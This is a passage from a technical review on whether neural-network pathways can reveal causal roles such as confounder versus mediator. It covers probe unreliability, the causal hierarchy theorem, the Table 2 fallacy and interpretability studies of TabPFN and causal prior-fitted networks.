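As the opening section showed, a probe that sees only A predicts W with 80% accuracy in the running example. One might expect this problem to go away when the layer also contains W, since the probe could then use the real thing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it needn't, even when W's own coordinate is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.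 (Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on separable data.)

Suppose a layer keeps W and A in separate coordinates. The W coordinate is positive when W = 1 and negative when W = 0, but closer to zero in borderline cases. The A coordinate is 1 for treated subjects and −1 for untreated ones. Suppose also that treatment matches W in the borderline cases and goes the other way in the clear ones:

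| Subjects with W = 1 | W coordinate | A coordinate | Distance from boundary, using W only | Distance, using W and A equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, treated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear, untreated | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The pattern is reversed for subjects with W = 0. Both probes classify every subject correctly, but the one that weights A and W equally keeps the nearest subjects further from the boundary, so training tends to produce that one.

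Suppose a researcher tries to remove W from the layer by deleting the direction that this probe uses. The new A coordinate is half the old A coordinate minus half the old W coordinate. A head that reads only this coordinate now responds half as strongly to the treatment, and it also responds to W. The researcher would conclude that A and W share a pathway, even though they were completely separate in the original layer.

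A least-squares probe, like the one in Conan's thesis, avoids this trap if the layer contains an exact linear copy of W, but not if the copy is noisy. In the running example, if the noise has the same variance as W and the layer also contains A, the best probe puts a weight of 0.39 on the noisy copy and 0.37 on A.

Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in language models. They trained classifiers on examples in which an unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers couldn't rely on it. They then removed the concept by repeatedly deleting the probe's direction, which should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept removed was the presence of negation words. That classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept had any correlation with the task in the data used for removal. On two sets of tweets, accuracy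 fell below 60%.

They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to make the probe fail. The probe's accuracy leveled off in line with the correlation instead of falling to 50%. In the running example, a layer that kept A and lost W entirely would still let a probe predict W with 80% accuracy, so that score can't show whether the removal worked.

The problem is easier to avoid here than in language because researchers can usually set A and W directly. If they run the trained network on 250 copies of each of the four combinations, A and W are independent, and a probe given only A predicts W correctly 50% of the time. This works less well when a confounder reaches the network only as a blend of several measurements, or when some combinations were missing from the training data and may produce unfamiliar activations.

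Another option is to train the probe for W on treated subjects only, following Kumar and colleagues' approach to obtaining a clean probe. A is then constant, so the probe can't use it to predict W. But 400 of the 500 treated subjects have W = 1, so always guessing W = 1 is still right 80% of the time. Using 100 treated subjects with each value of W lowers that to 50%.

### Controls for each problem

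| Possible problem | Control | Result that supports a real pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Other units work equally well | Exclude the units found and search again | No second set works, or the second is also separate from W |
| Almost any units would work | 100 random sets of the same number of units, from the same layers | The chosen set beats nearly all of them |
| The circuit depends on the sample | 100 bootstrap samples of subjects | The searches return similar sets |
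| The alignment is too flexible | Untrained networks, copies with shuffled weights, and held-out combinations of inputs | The alignment fails on the copies and holds on the new combinations |
| A stands in for W | Inputs in which A and W are independent | The result persists |
| One training run was unusual | 20 random seeds | Most networks give similar separation scores |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable under the bootstrap only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8. The circuits in their bootstrap experiments averaged 0.56, so they did not meet this standard.

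Showing that the selected units have a larger effect than random ones is necessary but weak evidence for a pathway. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a language model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons helped the model produce the right answer but carried no detectable information about the particular city.

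The same thing could happen in a network that estimates effects. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2A + c − 1), where c comes from another unit that always outputs 1. Setting c to zero cuts the effect of A from 2 to 1, although c carries no information about A. Replacing c with its value from another subject changes nothing, because that value is also 1. This is another reason to use values from other subjects instead of zeros, in the random sets of units as well as the chosen one.

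Researchers can directly compare lists of units from repeated samples within one network, but not from networks trained with different seeds. The numbering of units is arbitrary across seeds, so unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another. Two networks could both separate A from W perfectly and still have a Jaccard index of 0 between their treatment units. Comparisons across seeds should therefore use the separation scores and the share of the treatment's effect that passes through shared units.

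## Whether a pathway can show a variable's causal role

Suppose a network passes every test described so far. It has one pathway for A and a separate one for W, no other units work as well, and the result holds across samples and random seeds. Passing these tests would show how the network computes its predictions, but not whether W is a confounder. Whether W is a confounder depends on the process that generated the data, and very different processes can generate the same data.

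### One data set, four processes

In the running example, W influences A, and Y = 2A + 3W. In a reversed version, the treatment A is a coin flip and influences W, which is 1 for 80% of treated subjects and 20% of untreated ones. The equation for Y stays the same.

The expected counts among 1,000 subjects are again 400, 100, 100 and 400, with the same outcomes as before. But W is now a mediator, meaning that the treatment works partly by changing it. The total effect of the treatment is

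$$2 + 3 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 3.8$$

Simply comparing treated and untreated subjects, which gave the wrong answer before, now gives the right one. Comparing subjects with the same W gives 2, which leaves out the benefit that comes through W.

A network trained on these data from the same random seed would have the same weights under either process. Every probe, ablation, patch and circuit search would therefore give the same result, as would any better interpretability method.

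Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, contrasts a drug trial in which the third variable is gender with one in which it is blood pressure, which the drug affects. Either process can produce any data that the other can. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) likewise concludes that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds.

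An analyst who knows that W was measured before treatment can rule out mediation, but adjusting for W may still be wrong. Pearl gives a causal diagram in which this happens, and the running example can be made to fit it. Suppose a hidden factor L₁, a coin flip, determines who gets the treatment. A second hidden factor, L₂, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. W is a test result that equals 1 when L₂ < 0.2 + 0.6L₁. The outcome is 2A, plus 3 if L₂ < 0.2 + 0.6A.

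Since A always equals L₁ in the data, Y again equals 2A + 3W. Yet the test result affects nothing, and the treatment effect is 3.8. Adjusting for W gives 2 because the adjustment makes the hidden factors related. Among subjects with W = 1, for example, all the untreated have L₂ below 0.2, while the treated can have values up to 0.8.

Finally, a single hidden factor could set A, W and Y together, in the same proportions. Giving or withholding the treatment would then not change Y.

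| Process | Effect of A on Y | Effect of W on Y | Correct comparison of treated and untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| W influences A | 2 | 4.2 | Within levels of W |
| A influences W | 3.8 | 3 | Plain |
| W reflects two hidden factors | 3.8 | 0 | Plain |
| One hidden factor sets A, W and Y | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A network that fits the data perfectly computes 2A + 3W in all four cases. The crude network from the opening section gave W no weight and estimated an effect of 3.8, which would be correct in the second and third cases.

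### The causal hierarchy theorem

This ambiguity is not a peculiarity of the example. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that it is the normal situation. They describe a process by a structural causal model, which has an equation for each measured variable and a probability distribution for the hidden factors that enter the equations. A complete model answers questions on three layers:

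1. **Seeing.** How do outcomes differ between people who took the drug and people who didn't?
2. **Doing.** What would happen if everyone took it?
3. **Imagining.** Would a patient who took the drug and died have survived without it?

The causal hierarchy theorem states that the answers on one layer almost never determine the answers on a higher one. To put this formally, write M ~ᵢ M′ when two models agree on every statement of layer i. A higher layer j collapses to layer i, relative to the true model M*, if

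$$M^* \sim_i M \;\Rightarrow\; M^* \sim_j M \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ with the same measured variables}$$

By the theorem, the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so if the true model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero. The proof assumes that the measured variables take finitely many values and that there are no causal loops. In fact, layer 2 never collapses to layer 1. When the variables are related at all, the proof builds a rival model in which one hidden factor determines everything, as in the last row of the table.

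In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But giving the drug to everyone would lower survival to 25%, while giving it to no one would raise it to 40%. The drug looks effective because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients who are naturally resistant to the disease. The researchers then construct a second model that generates the same data, but in which the drug has no effect on anyone.

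In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models, a topological term for a negligible set.

Even a sufficiently powerful neural network can't get around this, as Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They study neural causal models, which have a separate network for each variable and random inputs in place of the hidden factors. Replacing A's network with a constant simulates an intervention on A.

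For any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches its observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions. But training on observational data may not find that model. The set of true models for which matching the observational distribution guarantees matching the interventional ones has measure zero.

In the running example, such a model would have networks for A, W and Y. If W is a confounder, A's network takes W as an input. If W is a mediator, W's network takes A as an input. The network for Y can be the same in both cases. An ordinary outcome network contains only the network for Y, so it lacks the parts that distinguish a confounder from a mediator.

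Causal inference from observational data is still possible under these theorems, but it needs assumptions. Xia and colleagues assume that the causal diagram is known. Their algorithm trains two neural causal models that obey the diagram and fit the data, one with the largest possible effect and one with the smallest. If the two models agree on the effect, the data and the diagram together determine it.

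With a diagram in which W influences A and no hidden common causes exist, both models would give an effect of 2. If the diagram also allowed a hidden common cause of A and Y, and Y could range from 0 to 5, the effect could be anywhere from −0.6 to 4.4. Reporting such a range is called partial identification. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, recommend it over treating these cases as entirely uninformative.

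### The Table 2 fallacy

Even when the diagram is right and W is a confounder, the size of its pathway is easy to misread. Epidemiologists know the same mistake from regression. The second table in a medical paper often lists coefficients from a single model for the treatment and every covariate. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn that readers tend to interpret all these coefficients as the same kind of effect.

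Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age. In their diagram, smoking affects both the risk of infection and the risk of stroke. The coefficient for HIV is then a total effect, but the coefficient for smoking is only a direct effect, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes through infection.

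In the running example, patching the confounder's pathway changes the output by 3. This is the direct effect of W, not its total effect of 4.2. Westreich and Greenland suggest using separate models for the total effects of covariates. Here, that would be a model with W as its only input. The average outcome is 4.6 when W = 1 and 0.4 when W = 0, and the difference is the total effect of 4.2.

The coefficient may not even be a direct effect. Suppose an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke but affects HIV only through smoking. Adjusting for smoking and age still gives the right effect of HIV, but the coefficients for smoking and age are both confounded. The age coefficient is confounded because age and the unmeasured factor become related among people who smoke the same amount, as the two hidden factors did in the earlier example.

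The same can happen in a network. Suppose W is a test result that exactly matches the severity of a disease, and doctors prescribe according to the test. Severity, not the test result, adds 3 to the outcome. The network still computes 2A + 3W, and its estimate of 2 for the treatment is correct. But falsifying a test result would affect the patient's outcome only by making treatment more likely, which adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. The W pathway therefore adjusts for severity correctly, even though the 3 it contributes is not an effect of W.

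Shared units raise a similar problem. A unit that combines A and W may correctly predict that the treatment works better for patients with W = 1. Westreich and Greenland point out that such a difference could come from an unmeasured factor associated with the covariate. In that case, changing W would not make the treatment work better.

*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* describes the practice as still common and illustrates the problem with data on nearly three million births in California. Pathway diagrams make the same mistake easy, especially when they label one route "treatment" and another "confounder" and give a number for each.

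### What a pathway can check

Pathway evidence can still show whether the network does what the analyst's assumptions require. An analyst who assumes W is a confounder needs the outcome model to respond to W. If damaging or patching the network shows that W has no pathway, the estimate from that model is probably biased, although TMLE with a good propensity score could still correct the bias.

If the analyst instead assumes that W is a mediator and wants the total effect, the presence of a pathway is the warning sign. Flipping A while holding W fixed gives 2 and misses the 1.8 that goes through W. Whether the same finding about the network is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on an assumption that the analyst can't get from the network.

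This kind of check can be very reliable if it uses interventions and not just probes. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and change the parts of a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

A model can also use a confounder without fully adjusting for it. The penalized model in an earlier section would have passed a test for whether a pathway from W exists, but its weight on W was 1.85 instead of 3, and it overstated the treatment effect by about a third. A simple additional test is to check whether the prediction errors within each treatment group are related to W. In that model, they would rise by 1.15 from W = 0 to W = 1.

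A propensity head makes the network more likely to represent whatever predicts treatment, including confounders that it might otherwise leave out because they improve the outcome predictions only slightly. But a variable can predict treatment without influencing it. For example, a side effect of a drug can predict who took the drug better than any confounder does. In all four processes in the table, the correct propensity score is 0.8 when W = 1 and 0.2 when W = 0, so the head would learn the same function for each.

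If the analyst can assume that every covariate precedes treatment and that there are no hidden common causes, a covariate that only the propensity head needs is probably an instrument, and one that both heads need is probably a confounder. The designs that sort covariates by role depend on assumptions like these.

### What could make roles learnable

The most direct way to learn a role is to intervene in the world. If researchers randomized A in the running example, each of the four processes would give a different combination of results:

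| Process | Treated subjects with W = 1 | Untreated subjects with W = 1 | Difference in average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| W influences A | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| A influences W | 80% | 20% | 3.8 |
| W reflects two hidden factors | 50% | 50% | 3.8 |
| One hidden factor sets A, W and Y | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Even in the trial, the evidence comes from comparing the groups, not from the pathways. An outcome network trained on the trial data would compute 2A + 3W in each of the first two cases. The trial also does not fully determine W's role. If W were the test result that matches severity, the trial data would look the same as in the first row, and only intervening on W could reveal the difference. Applying the results to other patients also requires assuming that they would respond like those in the trial.

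Data from several environments can sometimes stand in for an experiment. Suppose a second hospital has similar patients but prescribes more freely. If W influences A, and the second hospital treats 90% of patients with W = 1 and 50% of those with W = 0, the share of patients with W = 1 stays at 50% overall but falls from 80% to 64% among the treated. If A influences W, and the second hospital treats 70% of its patients, the share with W = 1 stays at 80% among the treated but rises to 62% overall. The analyst can thus infer the direction of the arrow from which share stays constant. This inference assumes that the hospitals differ only in how they prescribe. If their patients differ too, either process could produce either pattern.

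Another measured variable can also help. Buijsman explains in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that independence tests can't show which of two variables influences the other, but sometimes can when there is a third. Suppose patients are assigned to doctors at random and some doctors prescribe more than others. If W influences A, the choice of doctor is unrelated to W overall but related to it among patients with the same treatment. If A influences W, the choice of doctor is related to W overall but unrelated to it among patients with the same treatment. This inference requires assuming that no independence in the data is a coincidence and that there are no hidden common causes. A hidden factor that influenced both W and A would produce the same pattern as W influencing A.

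Restricting the form of the causal functions may also reveal the direction of influence. Suppose the yes-or-no treatment were replaced with a dose that equals W plus random noise between −1 and 1. The noise is unrelated to W, as one would expect if W influences the dose. But W can't be a function of the dose plus noise that is unrelated to the dose, because a dose below 0 or above 1 determines W exactly, while a dose in between leaves both values equally likely. If the analyst assumes that every effect is a function of its cause plus unrelated noise, the only remaining direction is from W to the dose. The original example has no such asymmetry, since A matches W for 80% of subjects whichever came first.

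Some methods use pathways to infer causal arrows. Buijsman describes one that trains a separate small network to predict each variable from all the others. It multiplies the weights along every path from an input to an output, and if all the products are zero, it leaves out the arrow between those variables. It then searches for the best-fitting diagram without loops. This differs from examining a single outcome network because it uses a network for every variable and the search adds assumptions about what a good diagram looks like, but it still doesn't guarantee that any arrow is correct.

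Another method that Buijsman reviews trains many networks, each restricted to a different candidate diagram, and picks the diagram whose network generates the most realistic data. In 100 runs on the same data, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. One incorrect arrow appeared in 95 runs, so even strong agreement between runs is not good evidence that an arrow is real.

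## Evidence from models pretrained on simulated causal systems

Networks pretrained on many simulated tables are the existing networks most likely to represent causal roles internally, if any do. Whoever writes the simulator knows the causal graph behind each table and can use the correct effect as the training target. A network trained on only one table can't learn whether a variable W is a confounder or a mediator, because either can produce the same data.

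### Training on known graphs

Most research on how such networks work internally concerns TabPFN, which predicts outcomes in tables. TabPFN's developers simulated millions of tables from many structural causal models, hid some of the outcomes, and trained the network to fill them in (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026, *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*). After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a new table in which some outcomes are known, and the network predicts the missing ones in a single pass.

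This training rewards good predictions, whether they come from causes of the outcome or from its consequences. Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, which all appeared in 2025, share the general design but have a causal target. Stith and colleagues explain that the network receives an ordinary observational table during training, while the correct answer comes from intervening in the simulator. CausalPFN minimizes

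$$L = \text{mean over simulated systems of } -\log q\big(\mu_a(x) \mid x, a, \text{table}\big)$$

where μ_a(x) is the true average outcome for subjects with covariates x when the simulator sets their treatment to a, and q is the probability density that the network gives to that value. Do-PFN's target is a single simulated outcome under the intervention, and CausalFM's is the difference between a subject's two potential outcomes.

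Training on a causal target doesn't remove the limits set by the causal hierarchy theorem. If several processes could have produced a table, the network's best answer is the average of their effects, weighted by how likely the simulator makes each process. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) prove this in *FADO* for networks trained on squared error. In the four processes of the previous section, the effects of A were 2, 3.8, 3.8 and 0. If the simulator made all four equally likely, the best single answer would be 2.4, which is wrong for all four.

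*Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with only two variables, where the outcome is 0.25 times the treatment plus noise. A model trained on all kinds of causal graphs gave an equal mixture of two answers, one for each causal direction. When the researchers supplied the correct direction as an extra input, the output matched the true effect.

The models' training also covers different processes. According to Reuter and colleagues, Do-PFN's simulator doesn't restrict the graph, so Do-PFN has to infer each covariate's role as well as it can. CausalPFN's simulator produces only cases where adjusting for the covariates is correct, so in the running example CausalPFN should give an effect of about 2 whatever the role of W. CausalPFN might benefit from distinguishing confounders from instruments, but little in its training would teach it to recognize mediators.

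### How a table enters the network

All these models are transformers, which process a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers that represents one piece of the input. Each attention layer updates every token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

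Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe the architecture of TabPFN v2 in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. Roughly, each cell of the table becomes a token. The layers alternate between attention within a row, which can combine one subject's variables, and attention within a column, which compares subjects. The outcome has its own token in each row, and the network computes its prediction for a new subject from that subject's outcome token.

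TabPFN v2 normally puts two columns in each token and TabPFN-2.5 puts three, so a treatment and a confounder can share a token before the first layer. They might still have separate directions within that token, but a researcher who patches whole tokens couldn't tell them apart.

TabPFN has no dedicated input for a treatment, so users assign the roles themselves. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) queries TabPFN once with the covariates and treatment to predict the outcome, and again with the covariates alone to predict the treatment. Weckstein and colleagues also used TabPFN for both the outcome model and the propensity score in TMLE. In their harder simulation, the average bias with TabPFN was below 10%, compared with 15% for the best conventional method. TabPFN can therefore be useful for estimating effects even if it has not learned to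 distinguish treatments from confounders.

The effect-estimating models mark which input is the treatment, so some separation between treatment and covariates is built in, as it was in Conan's network. CausalPFN and Do-PFN take the treatment in the first column, Do-PFN also adds an indicator to that column, and CausalFM uses separate encoders.

### Roles in the outputs

It makes sense to check whether a network's outputs depend on a variable's role as confounder or treatment before searching for those roles inside the network. FADO, the model that Flaxman and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is well suited to this check because only the outcome column is marked, and the network estimates the effect of intervening on every other column.

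FADO's estimates differed from a standard measure of how much each variable contributes to a prediction. Variables caused by the outcome had high predictive importance, but FADO correctly estimated their effects as near zero. A variable that worked entirely through a mediator had little predictive importance once the mediator was in the table, but FADO detected its effect. On new simulated systems with linear relationships, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for estimates based on plain correlations. With hidden confounders, the figures were 0.74 and 0.60, so FADO lost most of its advantage.

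FADO's outputs clearly reflect more than predictive usefulness, at least on data like its training data. Results from Jung and colleagues' benchmark are less encouraging. They simulated a system once and gave the models different versions of the data, with either the confounder, a mediator, an instrument, or two noisy measurements of the confounder. The treatment effect was the same in every version, and each contained enough information to recover it under the benchmark's assumptions. No effect-estimating model was consistently the best. When the researchers changed the system without changing the true effect, the estimates still changed, by amounts that depended on the model. TabPFN paired with an explicit formula for each version was competitive and beat several of the causal models.

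### Reading causal arrows from TabPFN

In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) tested whether TabPFN v2's activations contain information about the causal graph. They froze TabPFN and trained a second network, the decoder, to turn its activations into a probability for every possible arrow between two variables. On 500 simulated data sets with 5 to 20 variables, the decoder outperformed several traditional methods for finding causal graphs. By one of two measures, it came close to a neural network trained specifically for the task. Activations from layers 4 to 6 worked best.

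The study has the control that Conan's probes lacked. Decoders did worse when trained on a randomly initialized TabPFN, or on the table before it had passed through TabPFN's layers. A copy of TabPFN that the researchers had deliberately made worse at prediction also gave worse graphs. Pretraining therefore adds information to the activations that helps decoders find the arrows in a causal graph.

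It is less clear whether TabPFN's activations encode a causal graph. The decoder has 3.6 million trainable parameters, most of the total, and was trained for 100,000 steps, each using 32 data sets with known graphs. Swelam and colleagues report that the decoder's design mattered about as much as the choice of activations. TabPFN might only summarize which variables are associated, leaving the decoder to infer the causal arrows.

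The data also made the task easier than ordinary causal inference. Half the samples in every test set came from interventions, and the input marked which values the researchers had set. The decoder's success is therefore not evidence that TabPFN can infer roles from observational data alone.

In their main test, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, measured the attention from the outcome token to each variable, without using a trained decoder. They tested whether direct causes of the outcome received more attention than the other variables. They simulated 300 linear systems and 300 nonlinear ones, each with 5 to 12 variables, and duplicated each column so that it filled a token by itself.

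For the linear systems, attention separated direct causes from the other variables with these AUROC scores, where 0.5 means guessing:

| Layer | Predicting a number | Predicting a category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| 8 | 0.962 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.941 |
| 11 | 0.983 | 0.926 |

By layer 8, direct causes received about three times as much attention as either indirect causes or variables that didn't influence the outcome. Li and colleagues call the jump at layer 4 a causal phase transition.

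However, the outcome was always the last variable in the causal order, so it affected none of the others. Its direct causes were exactly the variables needed to predict it, and given those, the others added no information. A purely predictive network would attend to the same variables. The linear systems also had normally distributed noise, and in such systems one generally can't tell from the data which of two linked variables causes the other. The near-perfect scores on the linear systems therefore probably depend on the outcome's fixed position.

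A fairer test would use an outcome that has effects as well as causes. Suppose the outcome is a disease, and it causes a symptom that tracks it closely. A good predictor of the disease should attend to the symptom, while a detector of its causes should ignore it. Li and colleagues' probe can't distinguish the two because it included no variable that was an effect of the outcome.

Even if the attention does track direct causes, it doesn't track the total effects needed for effect estimation. Attention and total effect were negatively correlated in every layer, because variables with large total effects were often several steps from the outcome. A treatment that works mainly through a mediator would therefore get little attention.

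A confounder differs from a mediator in the direction of the arrow between A and W, and the evidence that models represent this arrow is much weaker than the evidence for arrows into the outcome. In any single head, attention between pairs of input variables identified arrows barely better than chance. A probe that combined all six heads reached 0.60 to 0.68 and did no better in later layers than in the first. Some of that performance could come from detecting that two variables are related, without detecting which one influences the other.

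### Intervening on attention

Neither of these tests shows how TabPFN uses the information. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, patched and ablated the attention heads of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers with three heads each in its version for numerical outcomes. One task was y = ab + c, and the other was the square of the sum of 50 inputs. For each head, the largest effect of ablation on the predictions, in standard deviations, was:

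| Head | y = ab + c | Square of a sum of 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Ablating head 2 had the largest effect in both tasks, but the layer where the effect peaked moved from the first to nearly the last. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the second task's greater complexity. However, the effect in the second task was nearly as large at layer 0 (0.066) as at the peak (0.074). Head 2 stood out less under patching, because in the first task the best patches for all three heads restored similar amounts.

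Patching an entire layer restored about 100% of the prediction at every depth. The later layers depend only on what the patched layer passes on, so replacing all of it with values from the clean run must reproduce the clean prediction, however the network organizes its computation. The result therefore doesn't support Gupta and colleagues' interpretation that the representation is highly distributed.

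The first task resembles effect estimation. If a is the treatment, b changes the treatment's effect and c affects only the baseline, so the function has the form m(W) + A t(W). Gupta and colleagues also intervened on tokens labeled a, b and c, which could in principle have shown where the model combines the treatment with the variable that modifies its effect. Ablating a reduced the average prediction by 37%, ablating b by 39%, and ablating c by 1%. They conclude that c is dispensable, consistent with its additive role.

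That conclusion is hard to accept, since c accounts for half the variance in y. Positive and negative values of c may have canceled in the average, or the tokens may not correspond to the inputs. According to the paper, preprocessing turns the three inputs into seven columns: two versions of each input and a fingerprint column. Grouping these in threes gives tokens with three, three and one columns, so no arrangement gives each input its own token. In any case, the three inputs were independent, so none was a confounder.

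Biloš and colleagues found that when TabPFN v2 predicts categories, a new subject's row attends in layer 9 mostly to a few similar subjects, and the prediction is close to a weighted vote of their outcomes. Forcing the attention in that layer to be uniform cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49. The treatment's pathway in such a network probably runs partly through other subjects' rows, because changing a subject's treatment can change which subjects count as similar. A trace that followed only one subject's variables would miss that part of the pathway.

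### Steering toward causes

Steering means adding to a network's internal computation to push its output in a chosen direction. Li and colleagues added a constant to the outcome token's attention scores for variables that were causes in the causal graph. A constant of 2 multiplied each cause's attention weight by about 7.4 relative to the weights of the other variables.

Steering was tested on 144 simulated systems in which an intervention had broken the association between the outcome and a variable that didn't influence it. It raised the AUROC of TabPFN v2's predictions by 0.011 on average, or by 0.029 when its strength was tuned on the same kind of intervention. Steering with a random graph gave no gain. At a fixed strength, steering added 0.021 in v2 but only 0.003 in v2.5. Steering the attention between input variables, where the arrow from W to A would matter, slightly reduced accuracy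 in v2 at that strength.

These tests show that TabPFN v2 can make some use of a graph that researchers supply, but not that it has learned one. The gain suggests that the unsteered network was relying on variables that weren't causes. This makes sense for a network trained to predict, because such variables are useful until something breaks the association.

Gupta and colleagues tried to steer TabPFN-2.5 with a fixed direction in its activations. They took the average difference between runs with and without the product ab and added it to the first layer for new subjects. Both this direction and random directions had almost no effect. They think the steering failed because TabPFN works out the relationship afresh from each table. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation, since its probes could recover a function's coefficients from activations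 within one table but failed when applied to another. If TabPFN encodes causal roles the way it encodes coefficients, a pathway found with one table may not exist in the same form with the next.

### The same table with the roles changed

None of these studies compares a treatment's pathway with a confounder's, and all of them examine TabPFN, which has no causal training target. No study from 2026 seems to have looked inside Do-PFN, CausalPFN or CausalFM. *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes the approach of Do-PFN and CausalFM as black-box fitting.

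The decisive experiment would keep the table fixed and change only the columns' roles, most simply by marking A as the treatment in one run and W in the next. Flaxman and colleagues ran CausalPFN and Do-PFN with each column in turn as the treatment, but they did so to compare the models' estimates with FADO's rather than to study their activations. In the running example, CausalPFN should output 2 when A is the treatment and 3 when W is. Patching activations between the two runs could then show how far into the network a column's path depends on whether it is the treatment. This would not test whether the network distinguishes a confounder from a mediator.

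For that, A should remain the treatment while W changes from one to the other. The network needs to estimate the total effect of A, as FADO does, and accept information about the graph, as Reuter and colleagues' model does. Their model alone wouldn't be enough, because it predicts the outcome for a subject whose W is given, which is 2A + 3W in both cases. The difference between an effect of 2 and one of 3.8 appears only when the network accounts for how treatment changes W. FADO has just 14 million parameters, so retraining it with graph information as an added input should be feasible.

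One would then run the model on the same table twice, with the input stating first that W influences A and then that A influences W. The correct answers are 2 and 3.8, respectively. Since the weights and the data are identical, any difference in the activations must come from the stated role of W.

A harder version tests whether the network can infer the role. Add a column for which of two doctors each patient saw, and state in both runs only that the choice of doctor came before the treatment. The other columns stay the same:

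| A | W | Y | Subjects | Patients of doctor 1 if W influences A | Patients of doctor 1 if A influences W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 400 | 225 | 240 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 175 | 160 |

As in the previous section's doctor example, the choice of doctor is related to W overall only in the second version. If there are no hidden common causes, this is enough to determine the effect, which is again 2 or 3.8.

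If the network gives the same answer in both runs, it isn't using the role of W, so there is no such mechanism to look for inside it. If it gives the right answers, the next step is to patch activations from the mediator run into the confounder run and find the smallest set that changes the output from 2 to 3.8.

Those activations might encode W's role as a confounder or mediator, or only the answer from the original run. Patching them into a confounder run on a different table, where Y = 2A − 3W, can distinguish the two. The correct effect there is 2 if W is a confounder and 0.2 if it is a mediator. A patch that encodes the role should move the output to 0.2, while one that encodes the old answer should move it toward 3.8. On a third table, where Y = 2A and W has no effect, the correct answer is the same for either role, so a patch that encodes the role should not change the output.

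A patch that worked on many tables would be good evidence that the network had learned an internal variable for the role. One could then patch the columns for A and W separately in each run to see whether their pathways stay separate when W is a confounder and join when it is a mediator. If the patch worked only on the table it came from, the network might still be using the role correctly but representing it differently for each table, as TabPFN seems to do with coefficients.
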